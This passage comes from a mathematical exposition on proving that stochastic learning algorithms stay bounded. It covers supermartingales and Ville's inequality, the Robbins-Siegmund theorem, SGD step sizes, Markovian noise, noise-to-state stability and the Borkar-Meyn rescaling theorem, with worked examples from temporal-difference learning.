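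Small-disturbance ISS requires a further check, because each learner has a limit $d$ and its bound holds only while the other learner's error stays below that limit. In the example with bounds of 6 and 10, the first learner has to tolerate disturbances of size 10, so the calculation doesn't establish the bounds if that learner's limit is only 8. A limit above 10 is also insufficient if the second learner's error can exceed it early on, before the effect of the initial conditions has faded.

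## Proving boundedness when updates are random

The ISS bounds don't cover Gaussian noise, and an unlucky draw of it can raise any Lyapunov function. Proofs for random updates therefore require only that the function decrease in conditional expectation, meaning on average over the next draw, given everything that has happened so far.

### Supermartingales

Write $\mathcal F_k$ for everything known after $k$ steps. A random sequence $V_0, V_1, \dots$ is a supermartingale if

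$$\mathbb E[V_{k+1} \mid \mathcal F_k] \le V_k.$$

The standard example of a supermartingale is a gambler's fortune in a casino whose games are fair or worse. Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. If it kept swinging between a low and a high value forever, a gambler could buy at the low value, sell at the high one and make unlimited profits from games that are never favourable, which is impossible. So if $V$ is a function of the parameters that grows without limit as they do, and its value over the updates is a non-negative supermartingale, the parameters stay bounded with probability one.

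Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, adds a number:

$$\mathbb P\Bigl(\sup_k V_k \ge a\Bigr) \le \frac{\mathbb E[V_0]}{a}.$$

The probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. If we freeze the sequence when it first reaches 20, it is still a supermartingale, so its mean stays at or below 1. Since its values are never negative, at most a twentieth of runs can be frozen at 20 or more. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets one coin at a time at fair odds, until they have 20 coins or none, reaches 20 with a probability of exactly 0.05. The bound covers every step of an infinite run at once, whereas Chebyshev's inequality covers only one step at a time.

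The choice of $V$ matters as much as it did without noise. In the earlier example, two batches multiply the error $e$ by −2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 2.08 for $e^2$ and 1.2 for $|e|$, so neither is a supermartingale. For $|e|^{1/4}$ it is 0.992, which is below 1, so $|e|^{1/4}$ is a supermartingale. If the error starts at 1, Ville's inequality shows that the probability that $|e|$ ever reaches a million is at most $1/1{,}000{,}000^{1/4}$, or about 3%, even though the mean squared error goes to infinity.

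### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Additive noise breaks the supermartingale condition near the minimum. At the minimum itself $V$ is zero, and any noise raises it. In 1971 Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved a version of Doob's theorem that leaves room for this. As Neri and Powell (2024), in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem*, state it, let $V_k$, $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ be non-negative, integrable and known after $k$ steps, and suppose that

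$$\mathbb E[V_{k+1} \mid \mathcal F_k] \le (1 + a_k)V_k - b_k + c_k.$$

The term $a_k$ allows $V$ to grow in proportion to its current value, $c_k$ is an error added even when $V$ is zero, and $b_k$ is the expected decrease from the update. If $\sum_k a_k$ and $\sum_k c_k$ are finite with probability one, then, also with probability one, $V_k$ converges to a finite limit and $\sum_k b_k$ is finite.

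The proof turns $V_k$ into a supermartingale by bookkeeping. Take $a_k = 0$ and define

$$U_k = V_k + \sum_{i<k} b_i - \sum_{i<k} c_i.$$

The inequality gives $\mathbb E[U_{k+1} \mid \mathcal F_k] \le U_k$, and $U_k$ never falls below minus the total of the $c_i$. If that total has a fixed upper bound, adding the bound to $U_k$ gives a non-negative supermartingale, so Doob's theorem applies. If the total is finite in each run but has no fixed bound across runs, we stop the sequence just before the running total passes a level $K$, then let $K$ grow. To remove the factors $1 + a_k$, we divide $V_k$ by their product, which stays bounded because the $a_k$ have a finite sum.

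Neri and Powell point out that no general convergence rate is possible, because the theorem includes Doob's as a special case and supermartingales can converge arbitrarily slowly. They prove a weaker numerical result. For any non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, and any list of about 8 million non-overlapping time windows, there is at least one window in which the probability that the sequence varies by 0.1 or more is below 5%. A usable convergence rate requires an assumption about the size of $b_k$.

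### Stochastic gradient descent with diminishing steps

Stochastic gradient descent is the update $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta_k g_k$, where $g_k$ is a noisy estimate of the gradient, for example from a random batch of data. Assume that the loss $J$ is $L$-smooth, has a lowest value $J^*$ and grows without limit in every direction. Write $r_k = J(x_k) - J^*$ for the gap. Assume also that the estimate is correct on average and that its mean square grows no faster than the gap:

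$$\mathbb E[g_k \mid \mathcal F_k] = \nabla J(x_k), \qquad \mathbb E[\|g_k\|^2 \mid \mathcal F_k] \le \kappa\, r_k + \sigma^2.$$

The proof of boundedness then takes three steps.

1. Apply the smoothness inequality to one update and average over the next draw. The gradient estimate enters the first-order term only through its mean, so
$$\mathbb E[r_{k+1} \mid \mathcal F_k] \le \Bigl(1 + \tfrac{L\kappa}{2}\eta_k^2\Bigr) r_k - \eta_k\|\nabla J(x_k)\|^2 + \tfrac{L\sigma^2}{2}\eta_k^2.$$
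*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) describes this as the random counterpart of the ordinary descent inequality.
2. Match the terms: $a_k = L\kappa\eta_k^2/2$, $b_k = \eta_k\|\nabla J(x_k)\|^2$ and $c_k = L\sigma^2\eta_k^2/2$. If $\sum_k \eta_k^2$ is finite, as it is for $\eta_k = 1/(k+1)$, the theorem applies and $r_k$ converges to a finite limit.
3. In each run the loss therefore stays below some level. Since $J$ grows without limit in every direction, the points below that level form a bounded set, and the iterates stay in it. *Asymptotic Analysis of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) ends its boundedness argument in the same way, for a wider class of algorithms that multiply the gradient by a matrix.

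The usual second condition on the step sizes, that $\sum_k\eta_k$ is infinite, is needed for convergence, not for boundedness. Since $\sum_k \eta_k\|\nabla J(x_k)\|^2$ is finite, an infinite $\sum_k\eta_k$ forces the gradient to come arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, if $J = 2x^2$, the gradient noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the step sizes are $0.1/(k+1)$ and the parameter starts at 1, where the loss is 2, then $b_k$ outweighs the growth term. So $r_k$ rises in expectation by at most $c_k = 2\eta_k^2$ per step, and these errors add up to 0.033. Robbins and Siegmund also extended Ville's inequality to processes with such errors. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) gives a form in which the probability of ever reaching a given level is at most the starting value plus the expected total error, divided by that level. The parameter therefore reaches a distance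 of 10 from the minimum, where the loss is 200, with probability at most $2.033/200$, or about 1%, over the infinite run.

Each assumption on the loss excludes an example from earlier sections. The quartic loss $x^4/4$, which diverged when started at 3 even without noise, is not $L$-smooth for any $L$. The classification loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$ is smooth and its value converges, but it doesn't grow in every direction, so the last step of the proof fails and the parameter can go to infinity. The condition on the step sizes is sufficient but not necessary. On a quadratic with Gaussian noise, step sizes of $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ also keep the iterates bounded, although the squares of these step sizes have an infinite sum.

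If the loss is convex, the squared distance to a minimizer can replace the loss as $V$, even if the loss has kinks. *Incremental Stochastic Subgradient Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2008) uses this function to prove convergence to a minimizer with probability one. The proof allows gradient estimates to have a systematic error of size up to $\mu_k$, provided that $\sum_k\eta_k\mu_k$ is finite. With step sizes $1/(k+1)$, this condition excludes a constant bias, which would move the resting point.

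### Constant step sizes

Many training programs keep the step size constant, at least for long stretches. Then the errors $c_k$ never shrink, their sum is infinite, and the Robbins-Siegmund theorem no longer applies. The tool for this case is a Foster-Lyapunov drift condition, which requires $V$ to decrease in expectation only outside some bounded region. A common form is

$$\mathbb E[V_{k+1} \mid \mathcal F_k] \le (1-c)\,V_k + b$$

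with constants $0 < c < 1$ and $b \ge 0$. Taking averages on both sides and repeating gives $\mathbb E[V_k] \le (1-c)^k\,\mathbb E[V_0] + b/c$.

In the iteration $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 0.1w_k$, the $w_k$ are independent standard normal draws. With $V = x^2$, the expected next value of $V$ is $0.81x^2 + 0.01$. The variance of $x$ therefore settles at $0.01/0.19$, or about 0.053, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.23 from zero.

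Yet the sequence exceeds every bound $M$ in absolute value with probability one. If $x_k$ is not negative, any draw above $10M$ pushes the next value above $M$, and if $x_k$ is negative, any draw below $-10M$ pushes it below $-M$. Each step therefore crosses the bound with probability at least $p > 0$, where $p$ does not depend on the past. The probability of staying within the bound for $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

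The variance calculation supports boundedness in mean square, but the crossing argument rules out almost sure boundedness. How much this matters depends on the length of the run. Over a long run, $|x|$ exceeds 1 on about one step in 76,000. At a million updates per second, it would typically take about 11,000 years for $|x|$ to exceed 2.

The drift condition also limits how long the state can stay outside the region $|x| \le 0.5$. Outside it, the expected next value of $V$ is at most $0.85V$, so $V_k/0.85^k$ is a supermartingale until the state enters the region. If the state starts at 10, the probability that it has not entered the region within $k$ steps is at most $400 \times 0.85^k$, so it enters within 66 steps with probability at least 99%. It will leave again later, but the same argument applies after each exit.

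A smaller step size lowers the error floor but slows the approach to it, a trade-off that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes may not be worthwhile. Diminishing steps only partly avoid this trade-off. Chen and Maguluri show that with step sizes $\alpha/(k+h)$, their bound on the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/k$ only if $\alpha$ is above a threshold that depends on the contraction rate.

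The unboundedness in the example comes from the Gaussian tail, and noise from a finite dataset has no such tail. In the rule $x_{k+1} = (1-\beta)x_k \pm \beta$ from the section on Lyapunov functions, if $x_0$ is between −1 and 1, every later iterate is too, whatever the coin flips. *On the boundedness of the sequence generated by minibatch stochastic gradient descent* (2025) proves a more general result. Under some further conditions, the iterates stay bounded if the loss of every data point is convex, smooth and bounded below, and the step sizes stay below a limit smaller than $1/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant among these losses.

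### Rare spikes under a safe-looking drift

Some learning rules have diminishing steps but errors that shrink too slowly for the Robbins-Siegmund theorem. A small example is a noisy version of $\dot x = -x + 3\sin x$, whose trajectories end up between −3 and 3 when there is no noise. With $V = x^2$ and step size $T_n$, one finds

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1 - T_n)V_n + 9\,T_n$$

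up to terms of order $T_n^2$. The error $9T_n$ comes from the average update itself, so it is proportional to the step size and its sum is infinite. Linear Q-learning, which a later section covers, has the same difficulty.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, study the general condition

$$\mathbb E[z_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1-\alpha T_n)\,z_n + \xi\,T_n,$$

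where $\sum_n T_n$ is infinite and $\sum_n T_n^2$ is finite. If $z_n$ were not random, it would end up between 0 and $\xi/\alpha$. One might expect the same of the random sequence, but their counterexample rules this out. Starting from $z_0 = 0$, let

$$z_{n+1} = (1-T_n)z_n + X_{n+1}, \qquad T_n = (n+1)^{-3/4},$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is a spike of height $(n+1)^{1/4}$ with probability $1/(n+1)$ and zero otherwise, independently of the past. The average spike is height times probability, which is exactly $T_n$, so the condition holds with $\alpha = \xi = 1$. The mean of $z_n$ equals 1 at every step after the start.

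But the probabilities $1/(n+1)$ have an infinite sum, so by the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, infinitely many of these independent spikes occur with probability one. Each lifts $z$ to at least $(n+1)^{1/4}$, which is about 100 near step 100 million. The sequence is therefore unbounded in almost every run. The spikes are easy to miss because the probability of at least one between step $n$ and step $2n$ is only one half.

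To exclude such spikes, Liu and colleagues limit the size of each increment. They require a constant $B$ such that, with probability one,

$$|z_{n+1} - z_n| \le B\,T_n\,(z_n + 1).$$

In the counterexample, a spike is $n+1$ times as large as $T_n$, so no constant $B$ is large enough. If the limit holds, the distance from $z_n$ to the interval $[0,\ \xi/\alpha]$ converges to zero with probability one.

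The proof looks at the excess $u_n = \max(z_n - \xi/\alpha,\ 0)$ and squares it. While the excess is positive, the two terms of order $T_n$ combine into an expected change of at most $-\alpha T_n u_n$. What remains after squaring is the squared increment, which is of order $T_n^2$. Written out, this becomes

$$\mathbb E[u_{n+1}^2 \mid \mathcal F_n] \le \bigl(1 - 2\alpha T_n + 2B^2T_n^2\bigr)u_n^2 + 2B^2\Bigl(1+\frac{\xi}{\alpha}\Bigr)^2 T_n^2.$$

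Now the errors have a finite sum, and the original Robbins-Siegmund theorem applies to $u_n^2$. It shows that $u_n^2$ converges and that $\sum_n T_nu_n^2$ is finite. A positive limit would make that sum infinite, so the limit is zero.

In the sine example with bounded noise, $\xi/\alpha$ is 9 (the terms of order $T_n^2$ don't affect the limit), so $|x|$ ends up at or below 3, the same bound as without noise. The theorem as stated excludes Gaussian noise, because it requires the increments to stay within their limit with certainty. However, the proof uses that limit only to bound the average squared increment, so it would be enough to assume a bound on this average. Gaussian noise satisfies that weaker condition here. Liu and colleagues leave open how far the condition can be weakened. The theorem also proves only convergence to a set, so the parameters may keep moving inside the interval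 forever.

### Correlated noise

So far the noise has had mean zero given the past. In reinforcement learning, the data usually come from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the present one, and then successive errors are correlated. A small example is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta\,(-x_n + Y_n),$$

where $Y_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and changes sign with probability 0.1 at each step. In the long run both values are equally common, so the average update is $-x$. But a push of $+1$ now means an expected push of $0.8$ at the next step. For small step sizes, the mean squared error is about nine times as large as with independent signs. The correlation adds a term of order $\eta$ to the expected change in $V$, and this is too large for a direct use of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem.

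One remedy is to wait for the chain to mix, which means waiting until its state barely depends on where it started. In the example, the influence of the starting sign after $n$ steps is $0.8^n$, which falls below 0.001 after 31 steps. If $\eta = 0.001$, the parameter barely moves in that time, so one can compare $Y_n$ with the parameter from 31 steps earlier, from which it is nearly independent. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) write in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* that the usual form of this argument controls the bias only on average, so it gives mean-square bounds but no almost sure rates for individual runs. Qian and colleagues refine the argument by examining the parameters only at times far enough apart for the noise to average out in between. The values at these times form an almost supermartingale.

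The other remedy is to correct the Lyapunov function, using what probabilists call the Poisson equation. It asks for a function $H$ with

$$H(y) - \mathbb E[H(Y_{n+1}) \mid Y_n = y] = F(x,y) - \bar F(x),$$

where the right side is the noise in the update. $H(y)$ adds up all the future pushes to expect when the chain is now at $y$. In the example these are $y(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 5y$. Let $V = x^2/2$ and add a correction of size $\eta$:

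$$W_n = \tfrac12x_n^2 + 5\eta\,x_nY_n.$$

During one step, the first part changes by $-\eta x_n^2 + \eta x_nY_n$, up to terms of order $\eta^2$. The second part is expected to fall from $5\eta x_nY_n$ to $4\eta x_nY_n$, because the expected next sign is $0.8Y_n$. The two terms in $x_nY_n$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[W_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] = W_n - \eta x_n^2 + O(\eta^2).$$

The remaining error is as small as for independent noise.

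Liu and colleagues do this for average updates that contract in an arbitrary norm, combining the correction with the smoothed distance function from the section on Lyapunov functions. The corrected function is an almost supermartingale for step sizes proportional to $n^{-p}$ with $\tfrac12 < p \le 1$, whereas the method of selected times needs $p > \tfrac23$. At $p = 0.9$, the squared error falls faster than $n^{-\zeta}$ for every $\zeta$ below 0.8, while the older method gives this only for $\zeta$ below 0.35. A suitable $H$ has to exist, but the algorithm doesn't have to compute it. One always exists for a chain with finitely many states that can reach every state from every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

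The result assumes the chain's transition probabilities stay fixed. When a program chooses actions using the parameters it is learning, each update also changes these probabilities. Liu and colleagues' paper on the Robbins-Siegmund theorem treats this case by combining selected times with mixing. It assumes that the average update points inwards when the parameters are large, and that the transition probabilities become less sensitive to the parameters as the parameters grow. Under these assumptions, the parameters converge to a bounded set with probability one.

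### High-probability bounds

Ville's inequality gives loose bounds when the failure rate $\delta$ is small. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound on $V$ 100 times as large. If the noise can't exceed a fixed size, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives a much tighter bound for small $\delta$. It limits how far a sum of bounded, mean-zero steps can stray from zero. The resulting bound on the squared error grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, so it only doubles when $\delta$ goes from 1% to 0.01%.

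In reinforcement learning, the noise often grows with the parameters, so using this inequality seems to require the very bound one wants to prove. Chandak (2026), in *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation*, avoids the circle by looking at the first failure. Call step $k$ good if the error is below its target at that step. If any step is bad, there is a first bad one, and all steps before it were good. Up to that point the parameters were bounded, and therefore so was the noise, which allows Azuma-Hoeffding to bound the probability of a first failure at step $k$. Adding these probabilities over all $k$ gives a small total. The result, for contracting average updates and step sizes $\beta/(k+h)$ with $\beta$ large enough, is that with probability at least $1 - 3.3\,\delta$,

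$$\|x_k - x^*\|^2 \le \frac{C\log\bigl(d(k+1)/\delta\bigr)}{k+h} \quad\text{for all } k \ge 0,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ a constant.

In exchange, $h$ must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, so a user who wants more confidence has to start with smaller steps. With large early steps, an unlucky series of draws can multiply the error before the steps shrink. An earlier impossibility result, which Chandak cites, shows that step sizes chosen without regard to $\delta$ can't give this logarithmic bound when the noise grows with the parameters. With such step sizes, Chandak's bound holds only from a later step onwards. If the noise is bounded by a constant, the step sizes don't need to depend on $\delta$.

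### Noise measured by its covariance

Noise-to-state stability carries the idea of ISS over to Gaussian noise, using the noise covariance in place of the largest error. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025), in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*, work in continuous time, where the noise comes from Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many tiny Gaussian steps. Let $\Sigma$ scale that noise, and let $V$ be a function that is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit towards the edge of the domain. The system is noise-to-state stable if, for each failure rate $\epsilon$, there are functions $\beta$ in $\mathcal{KL}$ and $\gamma$ in $\mathcal K$ such that

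$$\mathbb P\Bigl\{V(x(t)) \le \beta\bigl(V(x(0)),\,t\bigr) + \gamma\Bigl(\sup_s\|\Sigma(s)\Sigma(s)^\top\|\Bigr)\Bigr\} \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{at every time } t.$$

The small-covariance version requires this only when the covariance stays below some fixed size.

The paper's introduction describes trajectories that enter a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and remain there with high probability. The definition is weaker because its probability bound applies to each time separately. A trajectory under persistent Gaussian noise can still eventually leave any bounded region, as the iteration $0.9x + 0.1w$ does.

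To check the property, one computes the expected rate of change of $V$. For gradient flow with noise of variance $s^2$ per unit of time in one dimension, taking the loss as $V$, this rate is

$$-J'(z)^2 + \tfrac12 s^2 J''(z).$$

The second term is new and comes from the noise. Noise moves the parameter equally in both directions, but where the loss curves upwards, the rise on one side exceeds the fall on the other. If the curvature is bounded everywhere, the noise adds at most a constant, which the proof compares with the squared gradient. Cui and colleagues obtain the same ranking of gradient conditions as for bounded errors. Noise-to-state stability replaces ISS, and its small-covariance and integral versions replace the two weaker forms of ISS.

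These guarantees can be very cautious, because random errors partly cancel. For the loss $\sqrt{1+z^2}-1$, a constant error of 1 sends the parameter to infinity. With random noise, bounding the curvature by its maximum of 1 proves stability only for $s^2$ below 2. But the actual curvature fades quickly with distance, so far from the minimum the expected rate of change of the loss is negative for every $s$, and the parameter's distribution converges to a fixed one at any noise level. By contrast, stability for the loss $\log(1+z^2)$ does depend on the noise level. The long-run density is proportional to $(1+z^2)^{-2/s^2}$, which has a finite integral only when $s^2$ is below 4. Above that, the probability of finding the parameter in any given bounded region goes to zero.

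Cui and colleagues also apply the theory to logistic regression and to learning the gain of a linear-quadratic controller. The curvature of the controller's loss is unbounded, so the learning rate has to depend on the gain. The guarantee doesn't extend to discrete updates with a constant step size. For the scalar plant $\dot x = u$, a single large error can make the gain destabilizing, as in the previous section, and Gaussian noise will eventually produce such an error if the run never ends.

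## Proving boundedness without finding a Lyapunov function

The proofs so far all need a function or a metric that satisfies the right inequalities, and there is no general method for finding one. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) proves a theorem that often avoids this search for noisy updates with diminishing step sizes. The theorem instead requires that a simpler rule, which describes how the update behaves very far from the origin, is stable.

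### The gap in the ODE method

The theorem fills a gap in the ODE method, a standard way to prove convergence that Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions*, trace to Ljung's work of 1977. Write the update as

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\bigl(h(x_n) + M_{n+1}\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the average update and $M_{n+1}$ is the noise. The method gives each update a duration equal to its step size and joins the iterates into a path. It then cuts the path into windows of a fixed length $T$ and compares each piece with the solution of the mean ODE, $\dot x = h(x)$, that starts from the same point. Later windows contain more and smaller steps. With step sizes $1/(n+1)$, a window of length 1 that starts at step 1,000 contains about 1,700 updates. The noise therefore averages out, and the gap between the path and the solution goes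 to zero. If the mean ODE has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, the iterates converge to it.

This comparison assumes that the iterates stay bounded. Both the noise and the error from moving in straight steps can grow with the parameters, so neither is guaranteed to vanish if the parameters go to infinity. Vidyasagar (2022), in *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods*, writes that theorems typically assumed boundedness until 2000. He finds this ironic, because Gladyshev had already proved boundedness in 1965 for updates that always have a component pointing towards the equilibrium.

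### The rescaling test

For $c \ge 1$, define

$$h_c(x) = \frac{h(cx)}{c}, \qquad h_\infty(x) = \lim_{c\to\infty} h_c(x).$$

This amounts to measuring the parameters in units of size $c$. As the unit grows, constant terms in the update become negligible, and only the terms that grow in proportion to distance remain. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The average update $h$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.
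2. The limit $h_\infty(x)$ exists for every $x$.
3. The origin is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of $\dot x = h_\infty(x)$.
4. The noise has mean zero given the past, and its mean square given the past is at most $C(1 + \|x_n\|^2)$ for some constant $C$.
5. The step sizes are positive and fixed in advance, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Under these assumptions the iterates are bounded almost surely. If the mean ODE also has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, they converge to it almost surely. For step sizes that don't shrink but stay below some threshold, Borkar and Meyn prove boundedness in mean square instead.

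Some statements of the theorem also require $h_c$ to converge uniformly on bounded sets, but Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar show that this requirement is unnecessary. The third assumption is global, although it looks local. Since $h_\infty(\lambda x) = \lambda h_\infty(x)$ for every $\lambda > 0$, a solution that starts far from the origin is a scaled-up copy of one that starts near it.

The proof follows the path from window to window. In each window, it divides the path by $r$, the larger of 1 and the path's distance from the origin at the start of that window.

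1. The rescaled path starts in the unit ball and follows the same kind of update, with $h_r$ in place of $h$ and $M/r$ in place of $M$. The original noise grows at most in proportion to distance, so the rescaled noise averages out even if the iterates are unbounded.
2. When $r$ is large, $h_r$ is close to $h_\infty$, so the rescaled path stays close to a solution of $\dot x = h_\infty(x)$. Choose $T$ so long that every such solution from the unit ball ends within ¼ of the origin. The rescaled path then ends within ½ of it.
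3. In the original units, a path that starts a window beyond some radius $R$ therefore starts the next window at most half as far out.
4. An unbounded path would have to keep jumping from inside this radius to ever greater distances within a single window. But the Lipschitz condition limits how much the path can grow in one window (by Gronwall's inequality), so this is impossible.

The radius $R$ may differ from run to run, and the theorem gives no numerical bound. For example, $h(x) = -20x$ passes the test because $h_\infty = h$. With no noise and step sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, the parameter's magnitude grows by a factor of 92,378 in the first nine steps, and the parameter reaches zero only at step 20.

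### Three examples

For a linear update, $h(x) = Ax + b$, the rescaled update is $Ax + b/c$, which converges to $Ax$ as $c$ grows. The test then reduces to checking that every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part (such a matrix is called Hurwitz). The earlier matrix with rows $(-1, 4)$ and $(0, -1)$ passes because both eigenvalues are −1, so we don't need to solve an equation for $P$.

The matrix often depends on an unknown data distribution, so we can't compute its eigenvalues directly. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *New Versions of Gradient Temporal Difference Learning*, say that the main challenge in applying the theorem to such algorithms is proving that the ODE is stable. They prove stability by recognizing their update rules as a well-studied kind of two-player dynamics. In off-policy learning, the matrix can also have an eigenvalue with a positive real part, as the next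 section shows.

For the update $h(x) = -x + \sin x$, the rescaled update $h(cx)/c = -x + \sin(cx)/c$ is within $1/c$ of $-x$, because the sine never exceeds 1 in size. As $c$ grows, the rescaled ODE therefore approaches $\dot x = -x$, which is stable. From a start at 100, the mean ODE $\dot x = h(x)$ reaches a point between 36.2 and 37.4 after one unit of time, close to the 36.8 that $\dot x = -x$ gives. From a start at 1, it reaches only 0.87, whereas $\dot x = -x$ would reach 0.37. The limiting ODE describes the behaviour only far from zero, which is enough for boundedness. Convergence to zero also follows here, because zero is the only equilibrium of the mean ODE and attracts every solution.

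The same limit holds for $-x + 3\sin x$, so its noisy version is bounded almost surely, even with Gaussian noise, which the increment condition in the previous section excludes as stated. The mean ODE has three equilibria, so the second part of the theorem doesn't apply.

The test fails for $h(x) = -x/(1+|x|)$. Every solution of its mean ODE converges to zero, but

$$h_c(x) = \frac{-x}{1 + c|x|} \to 0.$$

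Solutions of $\dot x = 0$ stay where they start, so the origin is not asymptotically stable and the theorem doesn't apply. The pull towards zero never exceeds 1, so in a window of length 10, a path that starts at 1,000 only gets to about 990. The rescaled path shrinks from 1 to 0.99, and by even less from further out. The update $+x/(1+|x|)$ has the same limit, but its path goes to infinity from every non-zero start, so no test based on $h_\infty$ alone can distinguish the two updates.

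A Lyapunov function $V$ can prove boundedness in this case. Vidyasagar uses the Robbins-Siegmund theorem to prove that the iterates stay bounded almost surely for Lipschitz $h$ and the same kind of noise. He assumes that $V$ lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance to the equilibrium, has bounded curvature, and satisfies $\dot V \le 0$. For $-x/(1+|x|)$, the function $V = x^2$ meets all three conditions. The squared distance also works for the rotation $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1$, where $\dot V = 0$. The rescaling test is inconclusive for this rotation because the eigenvalues are $\pm i$.

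Vidyasagar also gives conditions under which a suitable $V$ must exist, so that nobody has to find it. The mean ODE has to be globally exponentially stable, and the second derivatives of $h$ have to shrink at least as fast as one over the distance from the equilibrium. The update $-x + \sin x$ violates both conditions, although it passes the rescaling test. On the other hand, his conditions don't require $h_\infty$ to exist. An example is

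$$h(x) = -x\bigl(2 + \sin\log(1+x^2)\bigr),$$

whose pull keeps varying between one and three times the distance, however far out one looks. Borkar and Meyn have their own remedy for such cases. It is enough that, for all large $c$, solutions of $\dot x = h_c(x)$ that start at distance 1 stay within ½ of the origin after some common time. Here that time is at most 0.7.

None of these results covers the quartic loss $x^4/4$ from the first section, because its gradient is not Lipschitz.

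### Correlated data and unbounded traces

The original theorem requires noise with mean zero given the past, which excludes most reinforcement learning, where the data $Y_n$ come from a Markov chain. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extends the theorem to updates of the form $x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n H(x_n, Y_{n+1})$. Two earlier extensions made assumptions that important algorithms violate.

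A 2018 extension by Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar required the rescaled rule to be stable under the worst possible sequence of data. Suppose $H(x, Y) = A(Y)x$, where $A(Y)$ takes the values $1$ and $-3$ equally often in the long run. The average update, $-x$, is stable, but the parameter would grow if the data always gave $A(Y) = 1$, so this rule fails the worst-case condition. Liu and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning, usually only the average matrix has a useful property, and they know of no standard algorithm that the 2018 result covers.

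The other extension, in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, works with averages. It requires a drift condition on the Markov chain and, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a bound on the eighth power of the update's Lipschitz constant. Off-policy algorithms with eligibility traces can violate this. An eligibility trace is a fading record of the states visited so far, which lets one reward correct the value estimates of many earlier states. It follows the rule

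$$e_t = \lambda\gamma\rho_{t-1}\,e_{t-1} + \phi_t,$$

where $\phi_t$ is a vector of features describing the present state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the fading. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for off-policy data. It is the probability of the chosen action under the evaluated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collects the data.

Suppose $\phi_t = 1$ and $\lambda = \gamma = 0.9$. The evaluated policy always takes the first of two actions, and the data-collecting policy takes each with probability $\tfrac12$. Then $\rho$ is 2 or 0, so each step multiplies the old trace by 1.62 or by 0 and adds 1. A run of 20 first actions, which has a probability of about one in a million, raises the trace to about 40,000. Longer runs will eventually occur, so the trace is unbounded. Its average converges to $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3, but its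 mean square grows by a factor of at least $\tfrac12 \times 1.62^2 \approx 1.31$ per step and goes to infinity. The Lipschitz constant of the update is proportional to $\rho e$, so the eighth power of that constant has no finite average either.

Liu and colleagues replace the moment condition with one on running averages. For each function $g$ that matters in the proof, such as the update at a fixed $x$, they require that

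$$\alpha_n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(g(Y_i) - \bar g\bigr) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability one},$$

where $\bar g$ is the long-run average of $g$. For step sizes $1/n$ this is the strong law of large numbers, which Yu proved for off-policy traces in 2012. It does not need a finite mean square. More slowly shrinking step sizes need faster averaging, which the law of the iterated logarithm would provide. Liu and colleagues list as open whether that law holds for these traces. (It can't hold in the example above, because it requires a finite variance.) Their results for algorithms with traces therefore assume step sizes proportional to $1/n$.

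The weaker condition required a change in the proof. Earlier versions showed that the rescaled path follows the limiting equation in every late window. Liu and colleagues examine only windows that start very far from the origin and are followed by a window that starts even further out. If the iterates were unbounded, there would be infinitely many such windows, with starting distances going to infinity. Some subsequence of the rescaled paths would then converge to a solution of $\dot x = h_\infty(x)$, which shrinks toward the origin. In at least one of these windows, the path would therefore end closer to the origin than it started, but the windows were chosen so that it ends further out.

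With this theorem they prove that gradient temporal-difference learning, an off-policy method, converges with eligibility traces and without any projection. Earlier results for linear updates with Markovian noise required the average matrix $A$ to be negative definite, meaning that $x^\top Ax < 0$ for every non-zero $x$. In its simplest form, the matrix of this method is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

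The eigenvalues of $A$ are about $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, so $A$ is Hurwitz. But $x^\top Ax = -x_1^2$, which is zero for $x = (0,1)$, so $A$ is not negative definite.

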